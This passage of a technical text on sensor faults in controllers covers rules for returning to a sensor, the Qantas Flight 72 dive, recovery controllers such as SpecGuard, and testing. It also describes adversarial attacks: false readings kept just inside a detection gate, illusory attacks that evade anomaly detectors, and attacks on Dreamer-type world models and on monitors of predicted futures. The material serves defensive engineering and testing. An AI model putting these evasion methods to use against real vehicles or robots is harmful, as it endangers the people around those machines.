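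If the filter let its variance grow during the outage, the variance is now 11. Adding the sensor variance gives 15, so a 99% gate accepts innovations up to $\sqrt{6.63 \times 15}$, or just under 10 metres. The reading passes, the gain is 11/15, or 0.73, and the estimate moves 5.9 metres towards the true position.

Now suppose the engineer kept the variance fixed at 1 to save computing time. The gate's limit is then $\sqrt{6.63 \times 5}$, or 5.8 metres, so the gate rejects the reading. The robot drifts further, and the next correct reading is even further from the prediction. In this failure, called *lock-out*, the controller never returns to a working sensor.

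Real readings are noisy, so about one correct reading in eight would pass this fixed gate by chance. Each one that passes would move the estimate by roughly a metre, but the prediction drifts by about 1.2 metres between them, so the gap tends to keep growing.

If the wheels keep slipping, a growing variance only postpones lock-out, because steady drift eventually exceeds the widening gate. After 71 missed readings, even the wider gate would reject a correct reading. Engineers should therefore set the process noise from drift measured over whole outages, not single steps. A world model with a fixed limit on surprise needs a separate rule for returning to the sensor.

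### Rules for returning

| Rule | Problem it addresses | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold for returning than for leaving | Switching back and forth on borderline readings | Lock-out comes sooner if the score depends on the drifted prediction |
| A run of good readings | A single false reading that passes by luck | A steady false signal passes, and occasional rejections restart the count |
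| A score that ignores the history | Lock-out | Frozen images and realistic forgeries pass |
| Rollback to a checkpoint | False readings that have already entered the estimate | The drift comes back unless the controller has stored good readings too |
| Gradual blending | Sudden actions | The machine acts on a wrong estimate for longer |
| Full reset | Lock-out and accumulated drift | One false reading can replace the whole estimate |

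Choi and colleagues' software sensors used a lower threshold for returning to the real sensor than for leaving it. If the robot on the wet floor stopped using the beacon at an innovation of 5.8 metres but resumed only below 3 metres, 19 steps of drift would be enough to keep it from using the beacon again, instead of 36. A stricter return threshold works better with a score that doesn't depend on the prediction, such as the sharpness of an image.

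A run of good readings also works best when the controller compares the readings with one another. Two successive beacon readings should differ by about the distance the wheels covered, regardless of how much drift has accumulated. But a long unbroken run can take a long time to get. If a working sensor passes the test 95% of the time, a run of ten takes 13 readings on average, while a run of fifty takes 240, or four minutes for this robot. Requiring 45 of the last 50 readings to pass is more practical, since a working sensor meets that condition 96% of the time.

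The single-camera CARLA system avoids lock-out by testing each image without using its memory, and then resets its context. A check for movement would help catch the frozen images that this test misses.

Rollback requires a checkpoint without false data. Sridhar and colleagues save the state at regular intervals, and the commands sent since. Their simulated robot had an outer control loop and two inner ones. They require every checkpoint to hold values from the same moment in all the loops. Otherwise, one loop's latest checkpoint might predate the fault while another's contains false readings. The second loop would then have to start from an older checkpoint and predict over a longer period.

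If the controller has kept the readings it rejected and they turn out to have been good, the filter can go back to its state before the first rejection and process them in order. Running the model forward from a checkpoint without those readings doesn't remove drift, because the model repeats the same errors.

### When a correct reading causes a dangerous action

With the growing gate, the first good reading moved the robot's estimated position back by 5.9 metres. The robot had driven forward by about a metre since the previous estimate. The new estimate was better than the old one, but a controller that calculates speed from successive positions would calculate that the robot was rolling backwards at almost 5 metres per second, and might accelerate as hard as it could.

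Gradual blending limits the jump. If the estimate may move by at most half a metre per reading, the robot seems to travel at half its real speed, and the controller responds much more mildly. But correcting the full 8 metres takes 16 seconds, or longer if the wheels still slip, and during that time the robot steers by the estimate despite good evidence that it is wrong.

Another solution is to apply the whole correction at once and shift the stored earlier positions by the same amount, so that the correction isn't counted as speed. The controller can also limit acceleration and steering for the first few seconds after returning. Emergency braking should be exempt from that limit, because the first good image may show an obstacle.

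A full reset makes the largest jump. It replaces the estimate with the current reading and the variance with the sensor's variance, which cuts the robot's error from 8 metres to about 2. But if the reading is off by 20 metres, the new estimate will be too. The gate, whose limit is now 7.4 metres, will then reject the correct readings that follow, causing a new lock-out. The controller should therefore require a run of good readings before a reset. In a world model, a reset also erases stored information about things the sensors cannot currently observe, such as a pedestrian who has just walked behind a van.

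### Qantas Flight 72

A faulty rule for returning to a sensor caused the A330 accident mentioned earlier, in which flight computers let false spikes through. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth with 315 people on board when its nose suddenly dropped. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) published its final report in 2011.

The aircraft had three units that measured the angle of attack, and the flight computers compared their values 25 times a second. For most measurements, the computers used the middle of three values. For angle of attack, they used the average of unit 1, on the left side of the fuselage, and unit 2, on the right. This was because the sensors for units 2 and 3 were close together on the right side. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both could be wrong in the same way, and the middle value would then be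 wrong even if the left sensor was correct.

If unit 1 or unit 2 strayed too far from the middle value, the computers stored the last good result and used it for 1.2 seconds. If a unit strayed continuously for more than one second, they ignored it for the rest of the flight. Otherwise, after the 1.2 seconds, they accepted the next average of units 1 and 2. For that one sample, they did not compare the units with each other or apply their usual limit on how fast the result could change.

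Two minutes before the dive, unit 1 began to send brief false values. The computers filtered out almost all of them. Airbus later reproduced the recorded elevator movement by simulating the following sequence.

| Time since the first spike began | Unit 1 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | False spike | 2.3°, the stored value |
| Less than 1 second | Spike ends, so the computers keep the unit | 2.3° |
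| 1.2 seconds | Second spike, of 50.6° | 26°, the average of 50.6° and 2.3° |
| About 1.6 seconds | Second spike ends | Begins to fall gradually |
| About 3 seconds | No spike | Falls below the level that triggers a dive |

A real angle of 26 degrees would have put the wings well past the point where they stall and lose much of their lift, so the computers used 10 degrees of elevator to push the nose down. The captain pulled back on the stick at once, but it had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. The limit on the rate of change made this worse because it let the false value through and then slowed the return to the correct one.

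The aircraft pitched to 8.4 degrees below the horizontal and lost 690 feet before climbing back to cruising altitude. The dive threw almost everyone without a seat belt against the ceiling. It injured at least 110 passengers and nine crew members, 12 of them seriously, and another 39 received hospital treatment. A second, weaker dive came 2 minutes and 41 seconds after the first.

Airbus had chosen 1.2 seconds because it considered this the longest time that a stored value was usable during manoeuvres. After that, the computers had to take a new reading, whether or not the sensor had recovered. The rule was a late correction, made after a test flight in December 1991 showed that the previous version could reject unit 1 when only that unit was right. When Airbus checked the new version, it considered single spikes and steadily growing errors from one unit, but did not identify the danger of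 two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

The accident shows that letting a time limit end predictive mode without a new check of the sensor is dangerous, and this applies to a learned controller too. Comparing unit 1 with the other two at 1.2 seconds would have exposed the spike. The accident is not evidence about the accuracy of learned models, because the computers held an old value and did not predict a new one. Drift did not contribute either, since the stored 2.3 degrees was still a good estimate when the computers discarded it.

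A system should also stop readmitting a sensor that keeps failing. Airbus removed the stored value from its redesigned software. The software instead monitors each unit for oscillation and ignores an oscillating unit for the rest of the flight. The ATSB advises designers to examine how different input values affect a system in each mode, particularly during transitions between modes.

### When the time limit runs out

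If no sensor has passed the return test by the time limit, the controller needs a safe action that does not depend on the failed sensor. The limit from the previous section already leaves time for that action.

Slowing down is usually the best first step, and the controller can begin it well before the limit. With a deceleration of 6 m/s², a vehicle needs about 16 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 4 metres from 25 km/h. Slowing down also reduces how quickly errors that grow with distance build up, such as those from wheel slip or a slightly wrong heading, but it doesn't affect errors that grow with time, such as those from a missing gyroscope.

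A corridor robot can then stop where it is, but a car has to reach the shoulder first. Lu and colleagues describe such a target as a condition on the state, for example a sideways position between 9 and 10 metres and a speed of zero. A car aiming for the middle of that strip needs a position estimate accurate to half a metre to stop inside it. The controller must therefore start the manoeuvre while its prediction is still that accurate.

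For a drone, stopping means landing. In *SpecGuard*, Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) warn that a drone that lands whenever it detects an attack may come down in a dangerous place or where the attacker can seize it. An engineer should decide in advance where the drone may land and which sensors it needs to get there.

Handing over to a person works only if that person knows what has failed. The crew of Flight 72 had two minutes between the first false values and the dive. Stall and overspeed warnings kept sounding, but they got no instruction to switch off the air-data part of unit 1, the only action that would have prevented the dive. The ATSB concluded that it was not reasonable to expect this of them in the time available. In 2006, another crew had taken 30 minutes to switch off the same unit after a similar fault. In December 2008, a crew with a new Airbus procedure switched off a different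 faulty unit after 28 seconds. A handover message should therefore name the failed sensor and the action to take, and the machine must remain stable until the person responds.

### A recovery controller that follows flight rules

The machine can also switch to a controller designed for sensor failures. The simplest kind is designed only to prevent a crash, which may not be enough. Dash and colleagues simulated a drone flying at 30 metres, with a minimum permitted altitude of 25 metres, and falsified its gyroscope readings. An earlier recovery controller prevented a crash but then kept the drone at 15 metres, where it could have hit a building or a tree.

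Their own system, SpecGuard, learns to recover while obeying the rules of the mission. The developers first write each rule in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time. One of the 12 rules, for example, requires the drone always to stay more than 5 metres from obstacles. During training in a simulator, the controller earns a reward for each rule that depends on how well it complies. For a distance $d$ below the required minimum $\tau$, the reward is

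$$\rho = \frac{2}{1+e^{-k(d-\tau)}} - 1,$$

where $k$ sets how steeply it falls. Above the minimum, the reward is 1. With a minimum of 5 metres and $k = 1$, the controller receives −0.46 at a distance of 4 metres and −0.91 at 2 metres, so it can learn that moving away from an obstacle is an improvement even before it complies again. Controllers that learned from a simple reward of 1 or 0 broke rules in about 25% of cases without any attack. Those that learned from the graded reward broke none in 500 simulated missions.

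In a second phase of training, another learned agent chooses attacks that make the controller fail. SpecGuard uses DeLorean's method to reconstruct the affected parts of the state instead of acting on the false readings directly, so the controller only has to learn to cope with the remaining errors.

Dash and colleagues compared a version that flies the vehicle all the time with a standby version that takes over after an alarm. The standby version learned in about 5 hours instead of 20 and, after an attack, got the vehicle back within its rules three times faster. They used the standby version for the remaining tests. The table shows simulated results under attacks with large sensor errors. A recovery counted as successful if the vehicle got within 5 metres of its final waypoint without crashing or stalling.

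| System | Intended rule violations that occurred | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard | 13.5% | 92.1% |
| Normal controller with the same reconstructed state | 60.4% | 45.8% |
| Recovery controller trained without the reconstructed state | 67.9% | About half of SpecGuard's rate |
| Five earlier recovery methods | 67–79% | 37.5–46% |

The second row is the most informative because the normal controller received the same kind of corrected state as SpecGuard but recovered only half as often. In one simulated GPS attack, it crashed the drone. Dash and colleagues attribute this to overcompensation, the weakness of PID controllers described earlier. But SpecGuard had also trained on attacks and on the rules themselves, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from avoiding overcompensation.

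The comparison with earlier methods is harder to interpret because they were not designed to follow these rules. *SpecGuard* also says that DeLorean relies on the vehicle's original controller, whereas DeLorean's own paper describes a dedicated recovery controller. The version in the comparison may therefore have been weaker than the original.

SpecGuard still recovered 90.4% of the simulated vehicles when attacks introduced errors slowly enough to evade detection for a time. On real vehicles, it recovered in 18 of 20 drone missions and all 20 rover missions, with no collisions. The simulated vehicles that failed to recover missed the 5-metre target but did not collide with anything, so the recovery controller can be useful even when it cannot complete the mission.

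Most of these tests falsified only one type of sensor at a time. When Dash and colleagues falsified GPS and gyroscope readings together, the share of rule violations rose to 24%. SpecGuard depends on the sensors that still work, so a vehicle that may lose all its position sensors also needs a way to stop or land.

SpecGuard also needs a safe rule for returning to the sensor. It switches back to the normal controller as soon as a separate detector signals that the attack is over. The false readings in the tests had constant, rising or falling errors, so they did not include the pattern from Flight 72, in which a sensor appears to recover and then fails again. If the detector signals that the attack is over between two spikes, the normal controller will be active when the second one arrives.

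## Testing the system, including against an attacker who knows it

Designers tend to test for the faults they anticipated, as Airbus did before Flight 72. A system that acts on predictions has a detector, a model, a time limit and a rule for returning to the sensor. Each part can pass its own test while the combination fails.

### Tests for ordinary faults

An engineer should judge the system by *closed-loop* runs, in which the controller's actions affect what the sensors read next. Prediction accuracy on recorded drives can't replace these runs, because the next image in a recording is the same whatever the controller does, so a wrong action has no consequences. The engineer should also measure physical outcomes, such as collisions or distance from the planned path, because a high average reward can hide a few crashes.

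The results mean little without a comparison, so the engineer should also test three alternatives on the same routes with the same faults: a gated Kalman filter fed by a vision network, a controller that holds the last good value, and one that stops. All the systems should receive the same rejection signal, or a better detector may be mistaken for a better predictor. Repeating the runs while telling the controller which readings are false also helps, because it removes detection errors. Suppose a controller that substitutes the world model's predictions completes 70 of 100 runs with its own detector and 95 when told which readings are false, while one that holds the last value completes 93 when told. Detection errors then cause most of the failures, and the world model adds very little over holding the last value.

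Test runs with trustworthy sensor readings show how much harm false alarms do. Suppose glare would ruin one trip in 1,000, and substituting the model's predictions saves 80% of those trips, or one trip in 1,250 overall. If false alarms ruin one clean trip in 2,000, the system saves more trips than it ruins. But if glare were five times rarer, substitution would save only one trip in 6,250, and the robot would do better without it.

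Showing that false alarms are rare takes many runs. Choi and colleagues' software sensors raised no false alarm in 20 clean missions, but a system that raises one in every seven missions on average would do the same about 5% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that false alarms ruin fewer than one trip in 2,000 takes about 6,000 clean trips, none of them ruined by a false alarm.

Other runs should include real changes, such as a person stepping into the corridor, a door closing, or someone pushing the robot, so that the surprising reading is the correct one. The engineer counts how often the controller rejects these correct readings and checks that the robot still slows down when it does. Some of these events should happen during an outage, when the model cannot predict them.

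The tests also need to include long unbroken outages, because corrupting frames at random produces only short gaps between good frames. If a simulator corrupts 75% of frames at random, the longest gap in 1,000 frames is typically about 20 frames, or one second at 20 frames a second. A three-second gap would appear in only about one in 125,000 such runs.

The table compares these requirements with two of the main evaluations of substitution for learned policies: the Atari defence of Lin and colleagues and the driving experiments of Zollicoffer and colleagues.

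| Test | Atari defence | Driving in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop runs | Yes | Yes |
| Alternatives compared | A random action after each alarm | A median filter and other learned models |
| Clean runs | Yes | Yes, in the multi-sensor tests |
| Real changes in the world | No | Accidents and blocked roads, with a prescribed response |
| Long corruption | 200 frames, each still showing the game | Mostly a share of corrupted frames |
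| An attacker who knows the defence | No | No |

Neither evaluation compared the predictions with a gated filter or with holding the last good reading. This is a serious omission, because in the corridor example, holding the last good reading did about as well as substituting predictions during a short outage.

### Staying just inside the gate

Unlike glare, an *adaptive attacker* knows the defence and designs false readings to pass it. The filter from the radio beacon example has a gain of 0.2 and a 99% gate that accepts innovations up to 5.76 metres, so it rejects a sudden false reading of 30 metres. But the attacker can keep sending readings just under 5.76 metres beyond the filter's current prediction. Each one passes and moves the estimate by 0.2 × 5.76, or about 1.15 metres. The table assumes that the robot is standing still at 10 metres.

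| False reading number | Reading | Estimate afterwards | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8 m | 11.2 m | 1.2 m |
| 5 | 20.4 m | 15.8 m | 5.8 m |
| 10 | 26.1 m | 21.5 m | 11.5 m |
| 20 | 37.6 m | 33.0 m | 23.0 m |

After 20 readings, the estimate is 23 metres off, but the filter still reports a standard deviation of 0.9 metres. It has accepted a reading of 37.6 metres, which is further from the truth than the one it would have rejected at the start. The stealthy GPS attack on the rover exploited a similar weakness, because each accepted reading moved the prediction that the next reading had to match.

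### Which systems limit the hidden error

How far such an attack can go depends on the machine. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks*, analyse a linear system with an attacker who knows the dynamics, the filter, the true readings and the detector, and who controls every sensor. For a single quantity, the error $e$ between the true state and the prediction follows

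$$e_{k+1} = a\,e_k - L\,r_k + v_k.$$

Here $a$ is the factor by which a deviation grows when nobody acts, $L$ is the filter's gain, $r$ is the innovation and $v$ is a random disturbance. Normally the innovation contains the error, so a large error produces a large correction. An attacker who sets every reading also sets $r$, which removes this correction. The error then grows or shrinks by the factor $a$, as it does in predictive mode, while the attacker keeps adding to it.

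The hidden error has no limit if $a$ is above 1, but it does if $a$ is below 1, and for that case Murguia and Ruths calculate a region that contains, with a chosen probability, the errors the attacker can cause. If $a$ is exactly 1, whether the error has a limit depends on how the parts of the state are connected. When the state is a single position, a constant push makes the error grow forever. The next table uses a gain of 0.2 and an innovation of 5.76 metres throughout and ignores random disturbances.

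| $a$ | Error after 20 readings | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 m | 11.5 m |
| 1 | 23 m | No limit |
| 1.1 | 66 m | No limit |

A vehicle's position has an $a$ of 1, because a displaced vehicle does not return by itself. An attacker who controls every position sensor can therefore steer it any distance off course. The temperature of a tank that cools towards its surroundings has an $a$ below 1, so the same attack can do only limited harm.

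Murguia and Ruths also distinguish attacks by the alarms they cause. The attack in the example is a *zero-alarm* attack, since no reading fails the gate. A long run without alarms is suspicious, because a 99% gate normally rejects 1 in 100 good readings. But a working sensor has a 1% chance of passing 458 times in a row, so the lack of alarms becomes suspicious only after about that many readings, and the attacker needed 20. A *hidden* attack avoids even this sign by triggering alarms at the normal rate.

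The engineer can choose the filter's gain to shrink the region of possible errors. A lower gain gives false readings less influence, but it also slows the correction of real drift.

### Longer tests and trusted readings

A test that adds up evidence over many readings limits the attacker more than a gate does. The normalised innovation squared should average 1, but in the attack it is about 6.6 every time. Over 20 readings it would add up to 133, whereas the sum for a sensor without faults exceeds 37.6 only 1% of the time. To stay below 37.6, the attacker has to reduce each innovation to about 3.1 metres. Testing the average innovation is even stricter, because random errors mostly cancel in the average while the attack always pushes in the same direction.

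| Test, each with a 1% false alarm rate | Largest hidden push per reading | Error after 20 readings |
|---|---|---|
| Gate on single readings | 1.15 m | 23 m |
| Sum of squared innovations over 20 readings | 0.61 m | 12 m |
| Average innovation over 20 readings | 0.26 m | 5 m |

Longer windows reduce the push further, to about 0.12 metres per reading for an average over 100 readings, but this only slows the attack.

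An attacker who gives up control of the error's direction can pass every test of the innovations. The false readings only need to produce random innovations with the variance that the filter expects, which is 5 in this example. The estimate then wanders away from the truth because the readings no longer contain information about the robot. Wheel slip and the false corrections each add 0.2 to the variance of the error at every step, so the typical error is 3 metres after 20 readings and 20 metres after 1,000.

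A few readings that the attacker cannot falsify limit the attack much more. Suppose the beacon occasionally sends a reading with a digital signature. After 20 false readings, a signed one would differ from the prediction by 23 metres and fail the gate at once. To stay undetected, the attacker has to keep the error below about 5.8 metres, however long the attack lasts.

The signed readings should arrive at unpredictable times. If the attacker knows that one is due after 20 steps, they can push the estimate away for ten steps and back for the next ten. The error reaches 11.5 metres in between, and the signed reading still passes. A signature also proves only that a reading came from the beacon and that nobody altered it on the way. If an attacker manipulates what the sensor measures, for instance by feeding it a false satellite signal, the receiver will sign a false position. Protecting against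 this requires a sensor that measures the same quantity in a different way.

### Illusory attacks

The random false readings are a simple case of a more general attack. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, study false observations that follow a consistent dynamics of their own. Let $\rho$ be the probability distribution over everything an agent observes and does in a normal run, and $\rho_\nu$ the same distribution under an attack $\nu$. An attack is *$\epsilon$-illusory* if it reduces the agent's reward as far as possible while satisfying

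$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \rho_\nu) \le \epsilon.$$

If the divergence is zero, the attack is a *perfect* illusory attack. Every sequence the agent could record is equally likely with or without the attacker. The best possible statistical test compares these two likelihoods. Since they are always equal, no test of the agent's own observations and actions, including any based on a world model's surprise, can do better than guessing.

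Their smallest example has a single step. The world starts in state A one time in three and in state B two times in three, and the agent has to choose the action that suits the state. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces the expected reward from 1 to 0, but the agent then observes A two times in three, so the attack can be detected after enough runs. The perfect attack avoids detection by reporting B whenever the state is A, and A in half of the cases where the state is B. The agent still observes A one time in three, as it would without an attack, but the report is true in only a third of all runs. The expected reward falls to 1/6, so the undetectable attack does slightly less damage than always reporting the wrong state.

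Over many steps, the attacker in effect connects the agent to a simulation. In the experiments, the perfect attack mirrored the first observation, so a pole leaning right appeared to lean left. The later readings showed how this imaginary pole would respond to the agent's actions, while the real pole fell. The predictions and readings agreed throughout, so nothing would have triggered a substituting controller's predictive mode.

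The attack works only if the agent is uncertain about its starting state or something random happens afterwards. Otherwise, only the true observations would be consistent with the agent's actions. A robot that already has a good estimate of its state when the attack begins is therefore harder to deceive quickly, as the slow wandering in the beacon example shows. The attacker also has to know the dynamics and control everything the agent observes.

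Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the attacks on four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, holding a pendulum upright, and moving a one-legged hopper and a two-legged "half-cheetah". The agents had a learned anomaly detector combined with a CUSUM test, set to raise a false alarm in 3% of normal episodes. They compared these attacks with an earlier one that had learned only to reduce the reward. Each cell gives the agent's reward, then the share of episodes in which the detector raised an alarm.

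| Task | No attack | Earlier attack | $\epsilon$-illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 500 | 9 (100%) | 11 (4%) | 30 (3%) |
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (4%) | −1,205 (3%) |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 (96%) | −261 (2%) | 679 (3%) |
| Half-cheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (3%) |

The detector caught nearly every earlier attack but flagged the illusory ones no more often than normal episodes. The illusory attacks did less damage than the earlier one but still made three of the four agents fail almost completely. The perfect attack on the hopper was much weaker and left 71% of the reward. The attackers had tuned the $\epsilon$-illusory version to the sensitivity of this detector, as an adaptive attacker would.

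Ten university students also watched short videos of the pole and the pendulum and marked those that looked different from a normal example. They marked 34% of the normal videos, 32% of those with an $\epsilon$-illusory attack and 81% of those with the earlier attack. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference between the two attacks is large.

None of these agents acted on predictions after an alarm. To represent a response to the alarm, Franzmeyer and colleagues also scored the attacker zero for every episode in which the detector raised one. This scoring overstates how well a controller that substitutes predictions for sensor readings would do, because it has only a limited time to act after an alarm. Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that software alone may not be enough and that engineers also need to protect the hardware and the system around it.

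### Provoking rejection

An attacker can also make the system reject readings that it needs. This takes much less skill, because the image doesn't have to be convincing. A bright lamp pointed at the camera may be enough, and the controller then acts on predictions for as long as the lamp stays on. The balancing robot described earlier can tolerate at most 0.7 seconds of this.

A time limit on predictive mode lets the attacker force the machine to stop, which may be what the attacker wants. If the timer restarts after every accepted reading, the attacker can also switch the lamp off briefly before each limit expires. Each good reading corrects the drift, but the controller spends nearly all its time in predictive mode, and a person could step out during almost any gap between readings. The engineer should also limit the total time in predictive mode, for example to ten seconds in any minute,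 and slow the machine down as that limit approaches.

A stricter gate limits the slow attack but makes it easier for an attacker to get readings rejected. If the engineer replaces the 99% gate in the beacon example with a 95% gate, the slow attack can move the estimate by at most 0.88 metres per reading instead of 1.15. But the attacker can then get a reading rejected by shifting it 4.4 metres instead of 5.8, and the filter rejects five times as many good readings even without an attack.

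When a controller selects among several sensors, an attacker can target the ones that work. A controller that keeps the sensors whose readings best match the model's predictions will drop a good camera if someone makes its images differ from those predictions. It may then rely on another camera whose false images match them.

### False readings already in memory

The first false reading seldom raises an alarm. If the beacon's filter accepts five readings from the slow attack before a longer test raises one, its estimate is already 5.8 metres off, and substitution then carries that error forward. The same problem is harder to examine in a world model. A Dreamer agent's memory summarises everything it has observed, so the false images it accepted before the alarm influence every later prediction.

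The usual remedy is to restart from a state saved before the attack, as DeLorean does. To test it, the engineer should start the corruption at different times before the alarm, including some earlier than the oldest saved state.

#### The ARB4WM benchmark

In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured how much false images harm world-model agents, depending on when the images arrive and which part of the agent they target. They tested four Dreamer-type agents (Dreamer, R2-Dreamer, Dreamer-InfoNCE and Dreamer-Pro), which use the same recurrent latent state but learn to represent images differently. The 20 simulated tasks were ten from MetaWorld, in which a robot arm pushes, slides or presses objects, and ten from the DeepMind Control suite, such as walking and balancing a pole. Without an attack, the agents succeeded in 97% to 100% of the MetaWorld runs and scored 859 to 943 out of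 1,000 on the DeepMind Control tasks.

The attacker knew every parameter of the agent and made changes to the image that were meant to be invisible to a person. The attack had five versions, each aimed at a different part of the agent. Zhang and colleagues calculate a robustness score by averaging task performance over several attack strengths, where 1 means a perfect score at every strength. The table gives this score for R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four agents. The last column shows in how many of the 80 combinations of agent and task each version did the most damage.

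| Target | Effect the attacker seeks | MetaWorld | Control suite | Most damaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of action | Actions unlike the normal ones | 0.59 | 0.35 | 12 |
| Certainty of the policy | More random actions | 0.47 | 0.38 | 28 |
| Value estimate | A lower prediction of future reward | 0.50 | 0.35 | 32 |
| Latent state | A latent state far from the normal one | 0.60 | 0.39 | 4 |
| Dynamics | A posterior far from the prior | 0.65 | 0.42 | 4 |
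| None (random noise) | – | 0.87 | 0.82 | – |

Random noise did far less harm than any of the targeted attacks, so noise tests are a poor guide to how the system would fare against an attacker. Lowering the value estimate was very damaging, even though a trained Dreamer agent does not use that estimate to choose its actions. The policy works from the same latent state as the estimate, so a change that lowers the estimate also disturbs the policy.

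The attack on the dynamics did the most damage in only four cases, but the attacks may rank differently against a system that substitutes predictions for rejected readings. An attack that drives the posterior away from the prior also raises surprise, so it could push readings over the rejection threshold and keep the controller in predictive mode.

#### Early and late corruption

On four of the control tasks, Zhang and colleagues also varied the timing of the attacks. They attacked every frame, only the first or second half of the episode, or one frame in every two, four or six. The table shows the robustness score for two agents, averaged over the five targeted attacks.

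| Frames attacked | R2-Dreamer | Dreamer-InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| First half | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Second half | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Every second frame | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.95 | 0.93 |

Attacks in the first half did more damage than attacks in the second, although both affected the same number of frames. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the agent's memory, which carries early errors forward after the attack stops. That is plausible, but early errors also persist through the state of the body. A walking robot that falls during the first half starts the second half on the ground, even if its memory is accurate. An experimenter could separate the two effects by resetting the memory at the midpoint and leaving the body where it is.

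The agents lost little even without a defence when there were three good frames between attacked ones, so a test with scattered bad frames may make a weak defence look strong.

#### Defences that the attacker knows

The benchmark also measures what a defence recovers. If $R_{\text{clean}}$, $R_{\text{atk}}$ and $R_{\text{def}}$ are the scores without an attack, with an attack, and with both an attack and a defence, then

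$$\text{recovery} = \frac{R_{\text{def}} - R_{\text{atk}}}{R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{atk}}}.$$

A recovery of 1 means the defence restores normal performance, and a negative value means it makes performance worse. The *adaptive gap* is the recovery against an attacker who ignores the defence minus the recovery against one who takes it into account. Suppose an agent scores 900 normally and 300 under attack. A defence that raises the score to 600 has a recovery of 0.5. If the score reaches only 390 against an attacker who takes the defence into account, the recovery is 0.15 and the gap is 0.35.

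Zhang and colleagues tested three simple defences on eight tasks: compressing the image as a JPEG, smoothing it with a median filter, and adding random noise. Compression and smoothing recovered the most against an attacker who ignored them, but they had the larger gaps. Added noise had a small gap only because it recovered little, and it sometimes lowered the score. The defences helped most when the arm had to slide a plate, where the objects are large, and least in balancing a pole, probably because smoothing also blurs the thin pole. No defence in the benchmark replaced an image with a prediction.

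An attacker may not need access to the exact agent. In a simple reaching task, image changes calculated against Dreamer-InfoNCE cut the other three agents' scores by about three-quarters. Keeping the model's parameters secret is therefore weak protection.

### Stronger attacks and a missing test

The result of such a test depends on how hard the attacker tries. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for a damaging attack, starting from settings that worked on similar tasks and adjusting them after each trial. Against DreamerV3 on 26 Atari games, this search found attacks that caused an average normalised reward loss of 1.03, compared with 0.45 for a random search. On 20 control tasks, the losses were 0.68 and 0.35. An engineer who tries only a few attacks with standard settings may therefore greatly overestimate a system's robustness.

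An attack can also be smooth over time. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVA*, built image changes from only 32 fixed patterns and altered the mixture gradually from frame to frame. DreamerV3's score in Pong fell from 21 to 3, and its reward in a walking task fell by 26%. Their version of an illusory attack lowered the Pong score only to 16 and the walking reward by 17%. These averages come from five episodes per task. A detector that looks for sudden changes between frames could easily miss such an attack.

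Checking the model's predictions of the future is not a reliable safeguard either. Some robot models predict both the next actions and the images that should follow, and a monitor could inspect those images before the robot moves. In *BadWAM*, Li, Yang and Wang (2026) attacked two such models by making small changes to the camera image. One version of the attack tried to make the robot fail while leaving the predicted images unchanged. It reduced one model's success rate from 98% to 63% in 40 simulated tasks with a robot arm.

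Random noise of the same strength already reduced that rate to 71%, so most of the loss did not require a clever attacker. In one comparison, the attack that tried to preserve the predicted future changed it only 7% less than the unrestricted attack did. The experiments still show that a robot's actions can go wrong without a correspondingly large change in the future it predicts. The attack was also slow. Its strongest setting took about half a minute to compute for each new plan, which is possible in a simulator that waits but not on a moving robot.

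The main experiments in *ARB4WM*, *WMAttack*, *CIVA* and *BadWAM* did not include a system with substitution. *ARB4WM* and *WMAttack* cite the work of Zollicoffer and colleagues, but neither attacks their rejection method. It is therefore still unknown how well substitution withstands an attacker who knows about it.

Answering that question would require an attacker with more aims than lowering the reward. The attacker should know the policy, the world model, the rejection threshold and the time limit. In separate runs, they should try to stay below the threshold, provoke rejection, corrupt the memory before the alarm, and attack just as the controller returns to using the sensor. An automated search like the one in *WMAttack* could look for the most damaging version of each attack. The engineer should report the recovery and the adaptive gap separately for each aim, because an average could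 hide a single successful attack.
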